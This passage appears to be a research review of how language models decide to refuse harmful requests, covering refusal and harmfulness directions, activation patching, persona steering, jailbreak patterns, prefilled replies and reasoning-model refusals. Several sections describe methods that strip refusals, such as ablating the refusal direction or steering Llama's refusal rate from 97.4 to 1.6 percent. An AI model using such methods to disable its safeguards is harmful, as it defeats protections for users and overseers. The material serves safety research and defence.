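The sample is small for comparing judgment with refusal. In the three-dimensional moral subspace, the difference between the two transfer fractions was 0.21, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.07 to 0.39. This includes zero, so the test does not establish that the two outcomes differ. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that a clear answer would take about 140 pairs. The case for a difference therefore rests on the flat refusal curve. At 8 and 16 dimensions, the intervals for refusal lie below the estimates for judgment, but the judgment estimates are also uncertain. The new pairs replicated only the refusal curve, since the judgment figures come from the same pairs in every version of the analysis.

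OLMo is an unusual model for studying refusal because it often doesn't refuse. On requests graded by how harmful the user's intent was, it refused only about 17 percent even at the highest level. On a separate set of harmful requests, it refused about 60 percent. A change in the refusal projection may therefore not be enough to produce a refusal. However, the low refusal rate meant that OLMo's refusal projection could still increase. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) explains that patches give erratic results when refusal is already near its maximum, as it was in Llama on some requests.

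In a separate ablation experiment, Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo's moral judgment direction at one layer while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 74, and the model did not comply with any request it had previously refused. Removing random directions changed no decisions. Moral judgment may therefore affect refusal, or the judgment direction may contain something else that does.

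But removing the refusal direction at the same layer also raised the number of refusals, to 78. The model newly refused 33 requests and accepted 17 that it had refused before. Editing the model's weights to remove the refusal direction, however, eliminated refusals on the same kind of request. Ablating a direction at a single layer therefore does not simply turn its signal off in OLMo, so the result for the judgment direction is hard to interpret.

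### Broader use of moral content in Llama

In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the moral subspace at layer 12 transferred 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. Copying only the harm direction transferred 59% of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusal signal therefore seems to depend on about as broad a range of moral content as its moral judgments do.

The contrast with OLMo depends partly on the layer. The OLMo figures above come from layer 16. At layer 12, OLMo's fractions were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a gap of 0.10. The paper gives no intervals for the layer-12 fractions in either model. The evidence that judgment and refusal work differently in OLMo is therefore weaker at layer 12, though the moral subspace still transferred about twice as much of the refusal effect in Llama as in OLMo.

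Ablation gives some independent support for the result in Llama. Removing its refusal direction lowered its accuracy on 48 moral judgments from 75 to 60.4 percent, while removing random directions left it at about 75 percent. When Reblitz-Richardson removed only half of the component, accuracy fell by 8.3 points, although Llama still refused 90 percent of harmful requests. In OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy after removing the refusal direction stayed within the range produced by removing random directions. The drop in Llama would make sense if refusal and moral judgment use some of the same information. But it could also occur because the refusal direction contains moral content that the refusal decision does not use.

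The evidence for Qwen2.5-7B is inconclusive. The moral subspace transferred 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for harm alone, so the model's refusal signal seems to use more than a single harm direction. The gap between judgment and refusal was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25 on 19 pairs, so refusal may use moral content as broadly as judgment does, or somewhat less broadly. Changing GPT-OSS's written reasoning can reverse its refusals, but there is no comparable patching result for that model.

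### When the decision forms

Patching at successive layers can also show when information about a request stops affecting refusal, a point Reblitz-Richardson calls commitment. In Llama, replacing harmful content with its harmless counterpart lowered the refusal projection by 0.11 to 0.20 at layers 8, 12 and 14. At layer 16, the change was only −0.014, and its interval included zero. In OLMo, the same patch still had a clear effect at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that commitment occurs before layer 16 in Llama, halfway through its 32 layers, and at layer 16 or later in OLMo.

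"Commits" is a strong word for the result in Llama, because adding harmful content at layer 16 still raised the refusal projection by 0.142. At that layer, patching could still move the model toward refusal but not away from it. The size of the effect at layer 12 is also uncertain, since it was −0.11 in one test and −0.57 in another. Finally, a patch may have no effect because the model has already copied the information somewhere the patch does not reach.

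Measuring after this point can create an apparent difference between models. Reblitz-Richardson compared the effect $e$ of adding harmful content with the effect $d$ of removing it:

$$A = \frac{|e|-|d|}{|e|+|d|}.$$

A positive $A$ means that adding harm has the larger effect. For Llama at layer 16, $A = (0.142-0.014)/(0.142+0.014) = 0.82$. For OLMo it was −0.20, which suggested that Llama had a special tendency to lock in refusals. But at layer 12, the values for Llama and OLMo were −0.28 and −0.54, and most of the difference disappeared. Comparing models at a single layer can therefore confuse a difference in the information used for the refusal decision with a difference in the layer where that decision forms.

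Other studies place refusal later, but their measurements are not equivalent. Nguyen and colleagues found that patching had its largest effect in late layers in all three of their models, including their versions of Llama 3.1 8B. This does not show that those models decide late, because activations near the output already contain the result of earlier steps. Copying them can change the reply even if the model settled on refusal much earlier.

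*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its component networks. The difference between harmful and harmless requests peaked at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing, from a length of 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18. This order is consistent with the model detecting harm before it produces a refusal. However, activations usually get longer in later layers, so the growth alone is weak evidence for when refusal forms.

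More direct evidence comes from models that run the same layers several times. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) found that the models had information about harmfulness after one loop, before the direction that produces refusals had settled. The researchers then added the full-depth model's refusal direction after one loop. One model went from refusing harmful prompts 17 percentage points less often than harmless ones to refusing them 22 points more often. In the other two, refusals rose by similar amounts on both kinds of prompt. Only the first model could combine the early harm information with the added direction to refuse selectively. The researchers caution that the presence of harm information does not show that it causes refusal.

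### The model's persona

Refusal may also depend on the character a model adopts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B using a "compliant persona" direction, computed by contrasting instructions to answer everything fully with instructions to withhold information. Adding this direction at layer 20 reduced the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4 to 1.6 percent in Llama and from 69.0 to 31.9 percent in Qwen.

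In Llama, 42.2 percent of the steered replies counted as harmful, and 56.2 percent were neither harmful nor refusals, typically because they were incoherent or off topic. Replies to 50 benign prompts stayed coherent under steering, so the steering had not broken the model in general.

The researchers then tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction as well. Adding it at layer 14 left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6 percent, but adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8 percent, and adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised it to 65.5 percent. They conclude that the persona blocks the expression of refusal after the model has computed it.

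The experiment's design weakens this conclusion about location. The researchers added the persona direction at layer 20, so it could only act from that layer on. A refusal signal added at layer 14 had to pass through this intervention, but one added at layer 22 entered after it. The early addition may also have disrupted the model. One classifier rated 98.1 percent of the resulting Llama replies unsafe, but a different judge found almost no harmful information in them.

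A similar problem affects the most striking restoration result. When the researchers removed the persona component at layer 20, Llama's refusal rate returned to 96.8 percent. But they had added the component at that same layer, so removing it largely undid their own intervention. Removing it at layer 22 is more informative, because the model had processed the change for two layers. Refusal then returned to 85.9 percent in Llama and 75.7 percent in Qwen, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing the component at layer 24 restored refusal to only 49.8 and 38.3 percent, so much of the persona direction's influence on refusal had apparently taken effect by then.

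These results show that a signal in the later layers can override refusal. It is less clear that the signal represents a persona. The instructions used to derive it differ in whether they tell the model to answer or refuse, so the direction may represent willingness to answer instead. Its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it is not simply the reverse of that direction, though the two may still be related. A persona direction derived from instructions that don't mention answering or refusing would be a better test. The study also does not report what happens when the persona component is removed from an unsteered model, which would help show whether ordinary refusals depend on it.

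### A question followed by "yes"

A model can refuse one form of a message more often than another with the same overall meaning. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-VL-27B on harmful claims in three forms: a statement, a question, and a question followed by "Yes". Asking the question does not commit the speaker to the claim, but adding "Yes" does. Across 108 matched sets, the model refused 29.6 percent of the statements, 8.3 percent of the questions and 19.4 percent of the questions followed by "Yes". Adding "Yes" therefore restored only about half of the lost refusals.

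Xu and colleagues selected 13 cases in which the model refused the statement but neither of the other forms. In all 13, its output for the reaffirmed question endorsed the original claim. The model had evidently combined the question and the answer correctly but still didn't refuse.

They then looked for what was missing at layer 52 of 64. For each case, they subtracted the activations for the reaffirmed question from those for the statement, over the last 21 token positions, and added the difference to the run on the reaffirmed question. The model refused in 12 of the 13 cases. This is expected, because adding the full difference replaces those activations with ones from a run that ended in refusal. The result shows that the replaced activations are enough to change the outcome, but not which information in them matters.

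The researchers split the difference into two parts, one that lay along the change that occurred when the statement became a question, and the remainder. Adding only the first part restored refusal in 11 of the 13 cases, while adding the remainder or random directions restored it in none. When the researchers also removed the portion of the first part that lay along a refusal direction, the number fell from 11 to 1. Turning the statement into a question had therefore shifted the model away from refusal, and the affirmation had not fully reversed that shift.

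The same pattern appeared outside the 13 cases. The question form lowered the projection onto the refusal direction in 99 of 105 further samples, and the affirmation reversed 63 percent of the decrease. The question form still seems to have some effect on the refusal signal after the whole message has become an endorsement.

Patching other layers suggests that this effect reaches the final prompt positions fairly late. Xu and colleagues copied the activations at the last two positions from the statement into the reaffirmed question and measured how much this closed the gap in the model's preference for the first word of its reply. The patch closed at most 3 percent of the gap through layer 24, 40 percent at layer 37 and 87 percent at layer 51. The three forms were distinguishable from the first layer on, long before patching the final positions had much effect on the reply.

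The 13 cases are a small, deliberately selected sample, so the researchers also tested whether the missing signal was similar in other cases. They averaged the 13 differences and added the average to 15 new reaffirmed questions that the model had not refused. The model then refused 11 of them, compared with at most 2 when they added random directions of the same size. Adding the average also caused 2 new refusals among 26 benign prompts, so its effect was not specific to harmful claims.

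## Can a model recognize harm while it is already complying?

A model writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. It can therefore process harmful text in its own reply even if it missed the harm in the request. Most of the measurements so far stop at the end of the prompt. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues continued them into the reply, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then trained models to show both signals whenever harm appears, using a method also called HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling).

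### Two directions in the prompt and two in the reply

For the prompt, Chua and colleagues took the harmfulness and refusal directions from the same two positions that Zhao and colleagues used. Each direction is the mean for 300 AdvBench requests minus the mean for 300 harmless prompts, so the two directions differ only in position.

For the reply, they averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens and compared benign answers to harmless prompts, refusals of harmful requests, and harmful answers. The models would normally refuse to write harmful answers, so the researchers obtained these by ablating the prompt-side refusal direction. With $\mathbf{h}_B$, $\mathbf{h}_R$ and $\mathbf{h}_H$ for the averages over benign, refusing and harmful replies, the two new directions are

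$$\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{harm}} \propto \mathbf{h}_H-\mathbf{h}_B, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{ref}} \propto \mathbf{h}_R-\mathbf{h}_H,$$

each scaled to length one.

The refusal direction comes from comparing two kinds of reply to harmful requests, so the harmfulness of the request should largely cancel out. The harmfulness direction lacks this control because harmful answers follow harmful requests and benign answers follow harmless ones. It may therefore reflect the request, the text of the reply or the model's assessment of either.

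### The separation depends on the layer

In Llama, all four directions overlapped at layer 12, near the layer where the two prompt-side directions were most similar. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions were still aligned, and so were the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular. The separation was less complete within the reply, where the cosine between harmfulness and refusal fell from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27.

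Reblitz-Richardson's patching experiments suggested that whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses is mostly determined before layer 16. If so, the clean separation at layer 27 appears after the decision, and the directions are hardest to tell apart around the layers where information about harm still affects that decision.

Qwen differs from Llama. In the prompt, the cosine between its harmfulness and refusal directions stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, without Llama's peak. In the reply, the cosine between the two directions rose from 0.42 at layer 12 to 0.69 at layer 27. The reply's harmfulness direction had a cosine of only 0.31 with the prompt's harmfulness direction at that layer, so it was much closer to the reply's refusal direction.

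Chua and colleagues report that the four-direction structure also appears in Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma 2 9B, which makes five model families. They compared the models at layers chosen by this score:

$$(1-|\cos_{\mathrm{prompt}}|)\,(1-|\cos_{\mathrm{reply}}|)\,|\cos_{\mathrm{harm}}|\,|\cos_{\mathrm{ref}}|.$$

The first two cosines compare the harmfulness direction with the refusal direction, in the prompt and in the reply. The last two compare each direction in the prompt with its counterpart in the reply. Choosing layers by this score partly guarantees the result, because the score is high exactly where the structure is clear. Even at the chosen layers, separation in the prompt varied between model families and was weakest in Mistral and Qwen.

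### Three patterns of compliance

Chua and colleagues measured the prompt-side readings for three kinds of adversarial prompt that had succeeded. One gives the model a persona, another rewords the request, and the third hides it in computer code. In Llama at layer 27, each kind had its own pattern:

| Adversarial prompt | Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Suppressed |
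| Rewording | Negative | Active |
| Code | Close to benign | Close to benign |

The persona pattern is what we would expect if recognizing harm and refusing are separate. The rewording pattern is harder to explain, because the model complied even though its reading on the refusal direction was high. Either a high reading at layer 27 is not enough to cause a refusal, or the direction represents something else there. In Qwen, the two patterns were less distinct, because persona and reworded prompts had moderate to high readings on both directions.

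As in the study by Zhao and colleagues, the style of the adversarial prompts could also affect these readings. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, controlled for this by pairing each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and placing both in the same role-play text. Subtracting one from the other removes most of what the role-play text contributes by itself. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the harmful-minus-benign difference without role-play and $\boldsymbol\delta$ is the difference with it, the share of the original signal that survives is

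$$\rho = \frac{\boldsymbol\delta^\top\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2}.$$

When role-play turned a refusal into a non-refusal, this share in the late layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80 over the tokens of the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens that introduce the reply. When the model still refused, the share at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference back at those tokens, which restored refusal in up to 100 percent of cases at the best settings, but they computed and tested the difference on the same requests.

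This is better evidence for the persona pattern than the comparison in *HARC*, but the high share over the request is partly expected because the request contains the same words with or without role-play, and those words may account for some of the difference. The models also sometimes refused with less than a third of the usual signal at the start of the reply, so a weakened signal there does not by itself determine whether a model refuses.

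Each pattern may also depend on the model's pretraining run, not just on the kind of attack. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from separate pretraining runs. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each adversarial prompt. These rates had an average correlation of 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data. A Llama model pretrained again from a different random start might therefore respond differently to the same three attacks.

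### What reappears in the reply

The readings changed once the models began writing. Harmfulness and refusal readings were high for replies to persona and reworded prompts, close to those for plain harmful requests. They were moderate for replies to code prompts, but distinct from those for benign replies. Chua and colleagues conclude that a model recognizes harmful content while generating it, even if it missed the harm in the prompt, but that the refusal signal comes too late to change the reply.

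The high refusal reading may come partly from how the researchers built the directions. Compared with a benign answer, an average harmful answer has the refusal reading

$$(\mathbf{h}_H-\mathbf{h}_B)^\top\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{ref}} = \lVert\mathbf{h}_H-\mathbf{h}_B\rVert\,\cos(\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{harm}},\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The cosine is positive in both models, so ordinary harmful answers score higher along the refusal direction than benign ones. The researchers had ablated this direction in the model that produced these answers, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that the model was moving toward a refusal.

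Since $\mathbf{v}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ points from harmful answers to refusals, a positive cosine with the harmfulness direction means that refusals score higher on harmfulness than harmful answers do. But a refusal such as "I cannot help with that request" contains no harmful instructions, so the harmfulness direction must respond to something besides harmful text in the reply, perhaps the harmful request that is still in the context.

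### Recognition or a trace of the text?

A harmfulness reading taken during the reply could still mostly reflect the words the model has just written. Kwon found this effect in Qwen2.5 1.5B by supplying the first words of the reply to a harmful request. At the start of the reply, the reading on a harm direction derived from prompts was 2.80 with no supplied opening, 0.22 with an agreeable one, and −0.82 with an unrelated, harmless one. The request was equally harmful each time, so the reading depended heavily on the text at the measured position. The directions in *HARC* come from the reply itself and average over 32 tokens, which may make them less sensitive to individual words, but they need the same kind of check.

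A suitable control would vary the request and the reply independently. Researchers would test the same reply after a harmful request and a harmless one, then harmful and harmless replies after the same request. They would also match vocabulary, for example by comparing instructions for embezzling money with an explanation of how auditors detect embezzlement. If the signal reflects only the words, its readings should be similar for both texts, but if it reflects harm, they should differ. Timing could help too, since a reading that rises before the first harmful passage cannot be a trace of that passage.

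Even if a model judged a text harmful, that would not show that it recognizes the text as its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out a related ambiguity in refusals. A model that refuses to continue a harmful reply someone else inserted into its turn may have detected the insertion, or it may only be reacting to the harmful content.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used a design that could separate these. They gave Llama 3.1 70B replies to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by four other models, all formatted as its own turn. They measured the entropy of its next-token predictions, which is low when the model is confident:

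$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Entropy was lowest on the model's own text. Each of the other four models also had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's, but the base version of Llama did not. The experiment did not concern harm, but researchers could adapt it by comparing harmfulness readings on a model's own harmful reply and on another model's reply with matching content. Equal readings would suggest that the signal responds to harmful text regardless of which model wrote it.

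### Is it really too late?

Chua and colleagues took each group's reply-side reading at the token where it peaked. This shows how strong the signal became, but not whether it came too late to affect the reply. Testing that requires changing the signal at different points in the reply.

Kwon did this with agreeable openings, which reduced refusals of harmful requests to nearly zero. Adding the harm direction over the first half of a short reply, including the supplied opening, restored refusal in 42 percent of cases. Adding it over the whole reply did no better, and adding it over the second half restored refusal in only 6 percent, even at double strength. But when Kwon added the direction only to tokens the model had generated, even early in the reply, at most 3 percent of replies became refusals.

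Kwon had more success with a fuller change, adding the average difference between the activations of refusing and complying replies, over the early generated tokens. The model then refused 74 percent of new requests, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The model could still switch to refusing at that stage, but a signal of harm alone was not enough to make it do so.

This may happen partly because language models tend to continue text in the way it began. When Kwon blocked attention from the early reply to the supplied opening in a base model without safety training, the share of replies with harmful content fell from 64 to 25 percent. Since this model had no trained refusals for the opening to suppress, much of the opening's effect must come from ordinary text continuation.

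Refusal can also return much later in the reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied long harmful replies and then inserted the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. Without the inserted tokens, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text, but with them it refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500 tokens of such text. In open-weight models, probes detected harm with over 99.5 percent accuracy at the inserted tokens but did consistently worse at the last token of the reply.

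So it is "too late" to refuse only while the reply continues without interruption. Information about harm remains available, and the model can use it to refuse when the template starts a new turn. However, these refusals do not show that the model recognized the harm in its reply, because the original request was still in the context and the new turn gave the model another chance to refuse it.

### Training the two signals together

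Chua and colleagues reasoned that if attacks succeed because one signal can be active without the other, training the signals to appear together should make models more robust. They trained a small set of added weights, about 1 percent of the model's size. For a harmful request, with $p_{\mathrm{harm}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the cosine similarities of the activations to the two directions, the loss is

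$$L = \max(0,\,0.5-p_{\mathrm{harm}}) + \max(0,\,0.5-p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The loss falls until both similarities reach 0.5. For harmless requests, a similar loss penalizes any positive value. The same terms apply to the reply. Another term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones, and a final term trains it to refuse harmful requests.

Despite the method's name, this loss does not make refusal depend on recognition. Each term contains only one of the two similarities, so the model could learn to raise the refusal signal directly from the request. A lower rate of harmful answers would therefore not show that recognition had begun to cause refusal.

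The comparison covered the original models and five alternatives: fine-tuning on refusals, preference optimization, Circuit Breakers, RepBend and CAST. Circuit Breakers and RepBend use training to change the activations for harmful inputs, while CAST adds a refusal direction at run time when certain conditions hold. For four kinds of attack, GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each reply on a five-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to 0 to 1. They call the average an attack success rate, but 0.43 does not mean that 43 percent of attacks succeeded. In the table, over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused, and capability is the average over five benchmarks.

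| Method | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: over-refusal | Llama: capability | Qwen: harmfulness | Qwen: over-refusal | Qwen: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 0.109 | 0.668 | 0.632 | 0.091 | 0.714 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.239 | 0.647 | 0.257 | 0.339 | 0.630 |
| Preference optimization | 0.067 | 0.488 | 0.645 | 0.324 | 0.165 | 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 0.113 | 0.666 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.701 |
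| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.878 | 0.551 | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.559 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.026 | 0.717 |

HARC lowered the harmfulness score 4.67-fold in Llama and 4.75-fold in Qwen. Some alternatives reached lower scores, but they also refused far more harmless prompts. HARC's advantage is that it combines few harmful answers with few unnecessary refusals and unchanged capability. On CoCoNot, a second over-refusal test, its refusal rate rose slightly in Llama, from 0.074 to 0.081, and fell in Qwen.

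Since HARC also trains refusals directly, the important comparison is with the same training minus the coupling loss. An ablation study provides it for three of the four attacks, again with lower scores meaning less harmful replies:

| Training terms | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| Refusal text | 0.180 | 0.312 |
| Refusal text and preservation of benign answers | 0.233 | 0.400 |
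| The same, plus coupling in the prompt | 0.120 | 0.147 |
| The same, plus coupling in the reply | 0.113 | 0.217 |
| The same, plus coupling in both | 0.120 | 0.173 |

Refusal text and the preservation term together account for about 70 percent of HARC's total improvement in Llama and half of it in Qwen. Adding coupling in both places then cuts the remaining score roughly in half, so the coupling loss contributes too. But every version with coupling also uses refusal text, so the study can't show whether coupling works alone. The study also didn't apply the same loss to random directions, which would test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions matter or whether separating harmful from harmless activations along any direction would help.

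The ablation gives little evidence that recognition in the reply catches harm missed in the prompt. Adding reply coupling to prompt coupling left the average unchanged in Llama and made it worse in Qwen. Code prompts should have benefited most, because neither prompt-side signal registered them. Instead, their score worsened from 0.270 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.270 to 0.340 in Qwen, though these differences may be noise.

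After the full training, persona and reworded prompts had readings much closer to those of plain harmful requests, while code prompts stayed close to benign ones. Code prompts also remained the most successful attack, which fits the claim that the readings matter for behavior. Chua and colleagues explain the exception by saying that activations nearly perpendicular to both directions give the loss almost nothing to amplify. For a cosine loss, however, the size of the gradient with respect to an activation $\mathbf{h}$ at angle $\theta$ to the direction is

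$$\lVert\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\cos\theta\rVert = \frac{\sin\theta}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert},$$

which is largest when the two are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained none of the attack prompts used in the tests. Any protection had to carry over from other harmful requests, and code prompts probably resemble those least.

A direct test of the account would raise the harmfulness signal on harmless requests, before and after training, without directly changing the refusal signal. If training made refusal depend on recognizing harm, the same increase should cause more refusals after training than before. Readings of the signals can't settle this, because training optimized them directly, which makes them weaker as independent evidence.

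## How does written reasoning change when the decision is made?

Most of the models discussed so far start their answer as soon as the prompt ends. A reasoning model first works through the request in a chain of thought, which may run to hundreds of tokens, and then writes the answer the user sees. It could decide to refuse before it starts to reason, partway through, or only as it begins the answer. A refusal signal measured at the end of the prompt may therefore be measured before the model has decided.

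One way to find when a model decides whether to refuse is to stop it at some point in its reasoning and have it write the rest many times. If the outcome is always the same, the model had in effect decided by then.

### The same request, many chains of thought

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) applied this idea to four open-weight models. Two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-8B learned to reason by distillation, or training on text from a larger model. GPT-OSS-20B was also explicitly trained to reason about safety policies. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, the researchers sampled up to five chains of thought, then five answers after each. A language model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table gives the average standard deviation of these scores.

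| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers after the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of each drop comes from the method, because groups of five scores tend to show less spread than the pooled 25. If a model complied at random one time in ten, regardless of what it had written, the figure would fall from about 0.28 to 0.17, a drop of about 40 percent. The percentage drop for Qwen3-8B is no larger than that, but the 93 percent drop for GPT-OSS is far too large to explain this way.

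Individual prompts give clearer evidence. The distilled Llama model wrote five chains of thought about a request for help with identity theft and answered five times after each. It complied every time after two of the chains and refused every time after the other three. If the reasoning made no difference and each answer were a coin toss, the five answers would match within every chain for only about one prompt in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts with this kind of split in both models they examined further.

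The activations at such a prompt are identical in every run, because the runs diverge only once the model starts sampling its reasoning. A probe at the prompt can at best estimate how often the model will refuse. In the identity theft case, even the best prediction would be right only about 60 percent of the time. Outcomes varied much less for most prompts, so predictions could be more accurate. But a consistent outcome doesn't prove that the model decided early, since it may decide during its reasoning and reach the same conclusion every time.

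To find where the outcome settled, the researchers resampled after successive sentences of the reasoning, using 32 of the split prompts for each model. The variation in outcome mostly disappeared early in the distilled Llama, often after the first sentence, but declined gradually in GPT-OSS.

Very similar first sentences could lead to different outcomes. In the identity theft case, the model refused in all 15 runs when its reasoning opened by noting that someone was asking for this. When it opened by treating the same question as its own puzzle, the average compliance score was 0.98. The distilled Qwen model gave similar results with the same sentences. One difference between the two openings is that only the first mentions a request from someone. The pattern isn't strict, because another opening in the model's own voice mostly ended in refusal. The researchers also selected prompts on which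 the reasoning mattered most, so the result does not show that the first sentence usually determines whether a model complies.

### Steering against written reasoning

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how the reasoning interacts with activations in the distilled Llama model. They computed the difference in mean activations between 100 harmful prompts that the model refused and 100 harmless prompts, either at the end of the instruction or at the end of the reasoning. At each position, the paper's refusal and compliance directions are the same vector with opposite signs, so subtracting the refusal direction promotes compliance.

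Yang and colleagues first needed a reliable way to count refusals. On 50 replies that they labeled by hand, matching stock phrases identified every compliant reply but only 36 percent of the refusals, and counted the rest as compliance. Reasoning models often decline without a stock phrase. For example, one reply that Yamaguchi and colleagues scored as a flat refusal called the question sensitive and discussed its legal and ethical implications instead. Yang and colleagues therefore used a Llama Guard classifier, which correctly labeled 84 percent of the refusals and 88 percent of the compliant replies.

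By this classifier, the unsteered model refused all 100 harmful test requests from JailbreakBench. The researchers then subtracted the direction under different conditions and obtained these compliance rates, the steered ones at the most effective layer:

| Steering direction taken from | Reasoning | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Original | 0% |
| End of instruction | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
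| End of reasoning | Original, kept fixed | 43% |
| End of instruction | None | 70% |
| End of instruction | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No steering | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

Most refusals survived the steering when the original reasoning was kept, but almost none did when the model could write new reasoning under steering. In the last row, replacing the reasoning without changing the activations reversed about half the refusals. Yang and colleagues conclude that the refusal depends on the reasoning and the activations together. Yamaguchi and colleagues likewise found that ablating a refusal direction increased compliance in all four of their models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models and with more damage to general abilities.

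The 70 percent figure is harder to interpret than the others. The study reports no compliance rate for an unsteered model without reasoning, so some of the increase could come from removing the reasoning alone. It also doesn't compare the results with those from random directions. The difference between 39 and 43 percent is too small to mean much given the classifier's errors.

Like the standard refusal direction, this direction mixes harmfulness with refusal. In the examples that Yang and colleagues inspected, the original reasoning raised ethical objections and the steered reasoning left them out. Steering may have weakened the model's recognition of harm as it wrote, or it may have suppressed only the objections. Measuring activity along the harmfulness direction throughout the steered reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

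### A signal that falls just before the answer

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to predict refusal throughout the prompt and chain of thought. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal rose on harmful requests, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which belong to the fixed template that closes the reasoning. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

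The researchers interpret the high readings as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But they trained the probe on refusals of harmful AdvBench requests and ordinary replies from harmless conversations, so it may have learned to detect harmful content as well as refusal. In that case, the model could have recognized the harm throughout without ever intending to refuse, and the drop would mark the point where the activations began to reflect the coming answer.

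An ablation experiment by Yin and colleagues gives some support to the idea of suppression. They identified attention heads whose output lowered the refusal score at the closing tokens. Ablating about 3 percent of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 percent. Those heads therefore affect the outcome, but the experiment does not show whether they reverse an earlier decision or help make the only decision.

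They also found that cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. In the steering study, by contrast, removing the reasoning made compliance more frequent. The results probably differ because the studies used different requests. Yang and colleagues used requests that the model normally refuses, so the reasoning they removed had supported refusal. Yin and colleagues studied models that often comply, and whose reasoning tends to lead to compliance. Reasoning can thus strengthen or weaken refusal, depending on what the model writes.

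### Changing the outcome with supplied reasoning

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether reasoning could reverse GPT-OSS-20B's decision in both directions. He placed a short analysis in the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. When the analysis presented a benign request as harmful, the model refused all 7 requests that it did not otherwise consistently refuse. When the analysis presented a harmful request as acceptable, the model complied with 6 of the 10 requests it had been refusing, and with 5 of the same 10 in a repeat test.

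These samples are small. The 95 percent interval is 65 to 100 percent for the first result, and the same method gives roughly 31 to 83 percent for the second. The repetition does not cover a wider range of requests, so it mainly shows that the effect was not limited to one run.

Supplied analysis also differs from reasoning the model writes itself. The paper's example of an incriminating analysis ends with the conclusion that declining is the safe action, and that conclusion alone, without the argument for it, may have changed the model's answer. The test shows that text in the reasoning can change the decision, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-OSS changes its decision without supplied text. The resampling results suggest that such changes are uncommon on most prompts, because GPT-OSS's answers varied little even when its reasoning differed.

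The evidence that reasoning can reverse a refusal is the change in behavior, and the activations provided no further support. As the analysis favored compliance more strongly, the activations moved toward compliance along the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson compared this movement with movement along 500 random directions that matched the spread of the model's activations. Along about one in five of them, the activations moved at least as far. The new text changed the activations in many directions at once, so the movement was not specific to refusal.

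Reblitz-Richardson contrasts this reversibility with the early commitment seen in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result is about how far through the layers a decision forms within one pass, whereas the GPT-OSS result is about a sequence of tokens, each with its own pass through every layer. A model could commit in an early layer on every pass and still change its decision as the text grows.

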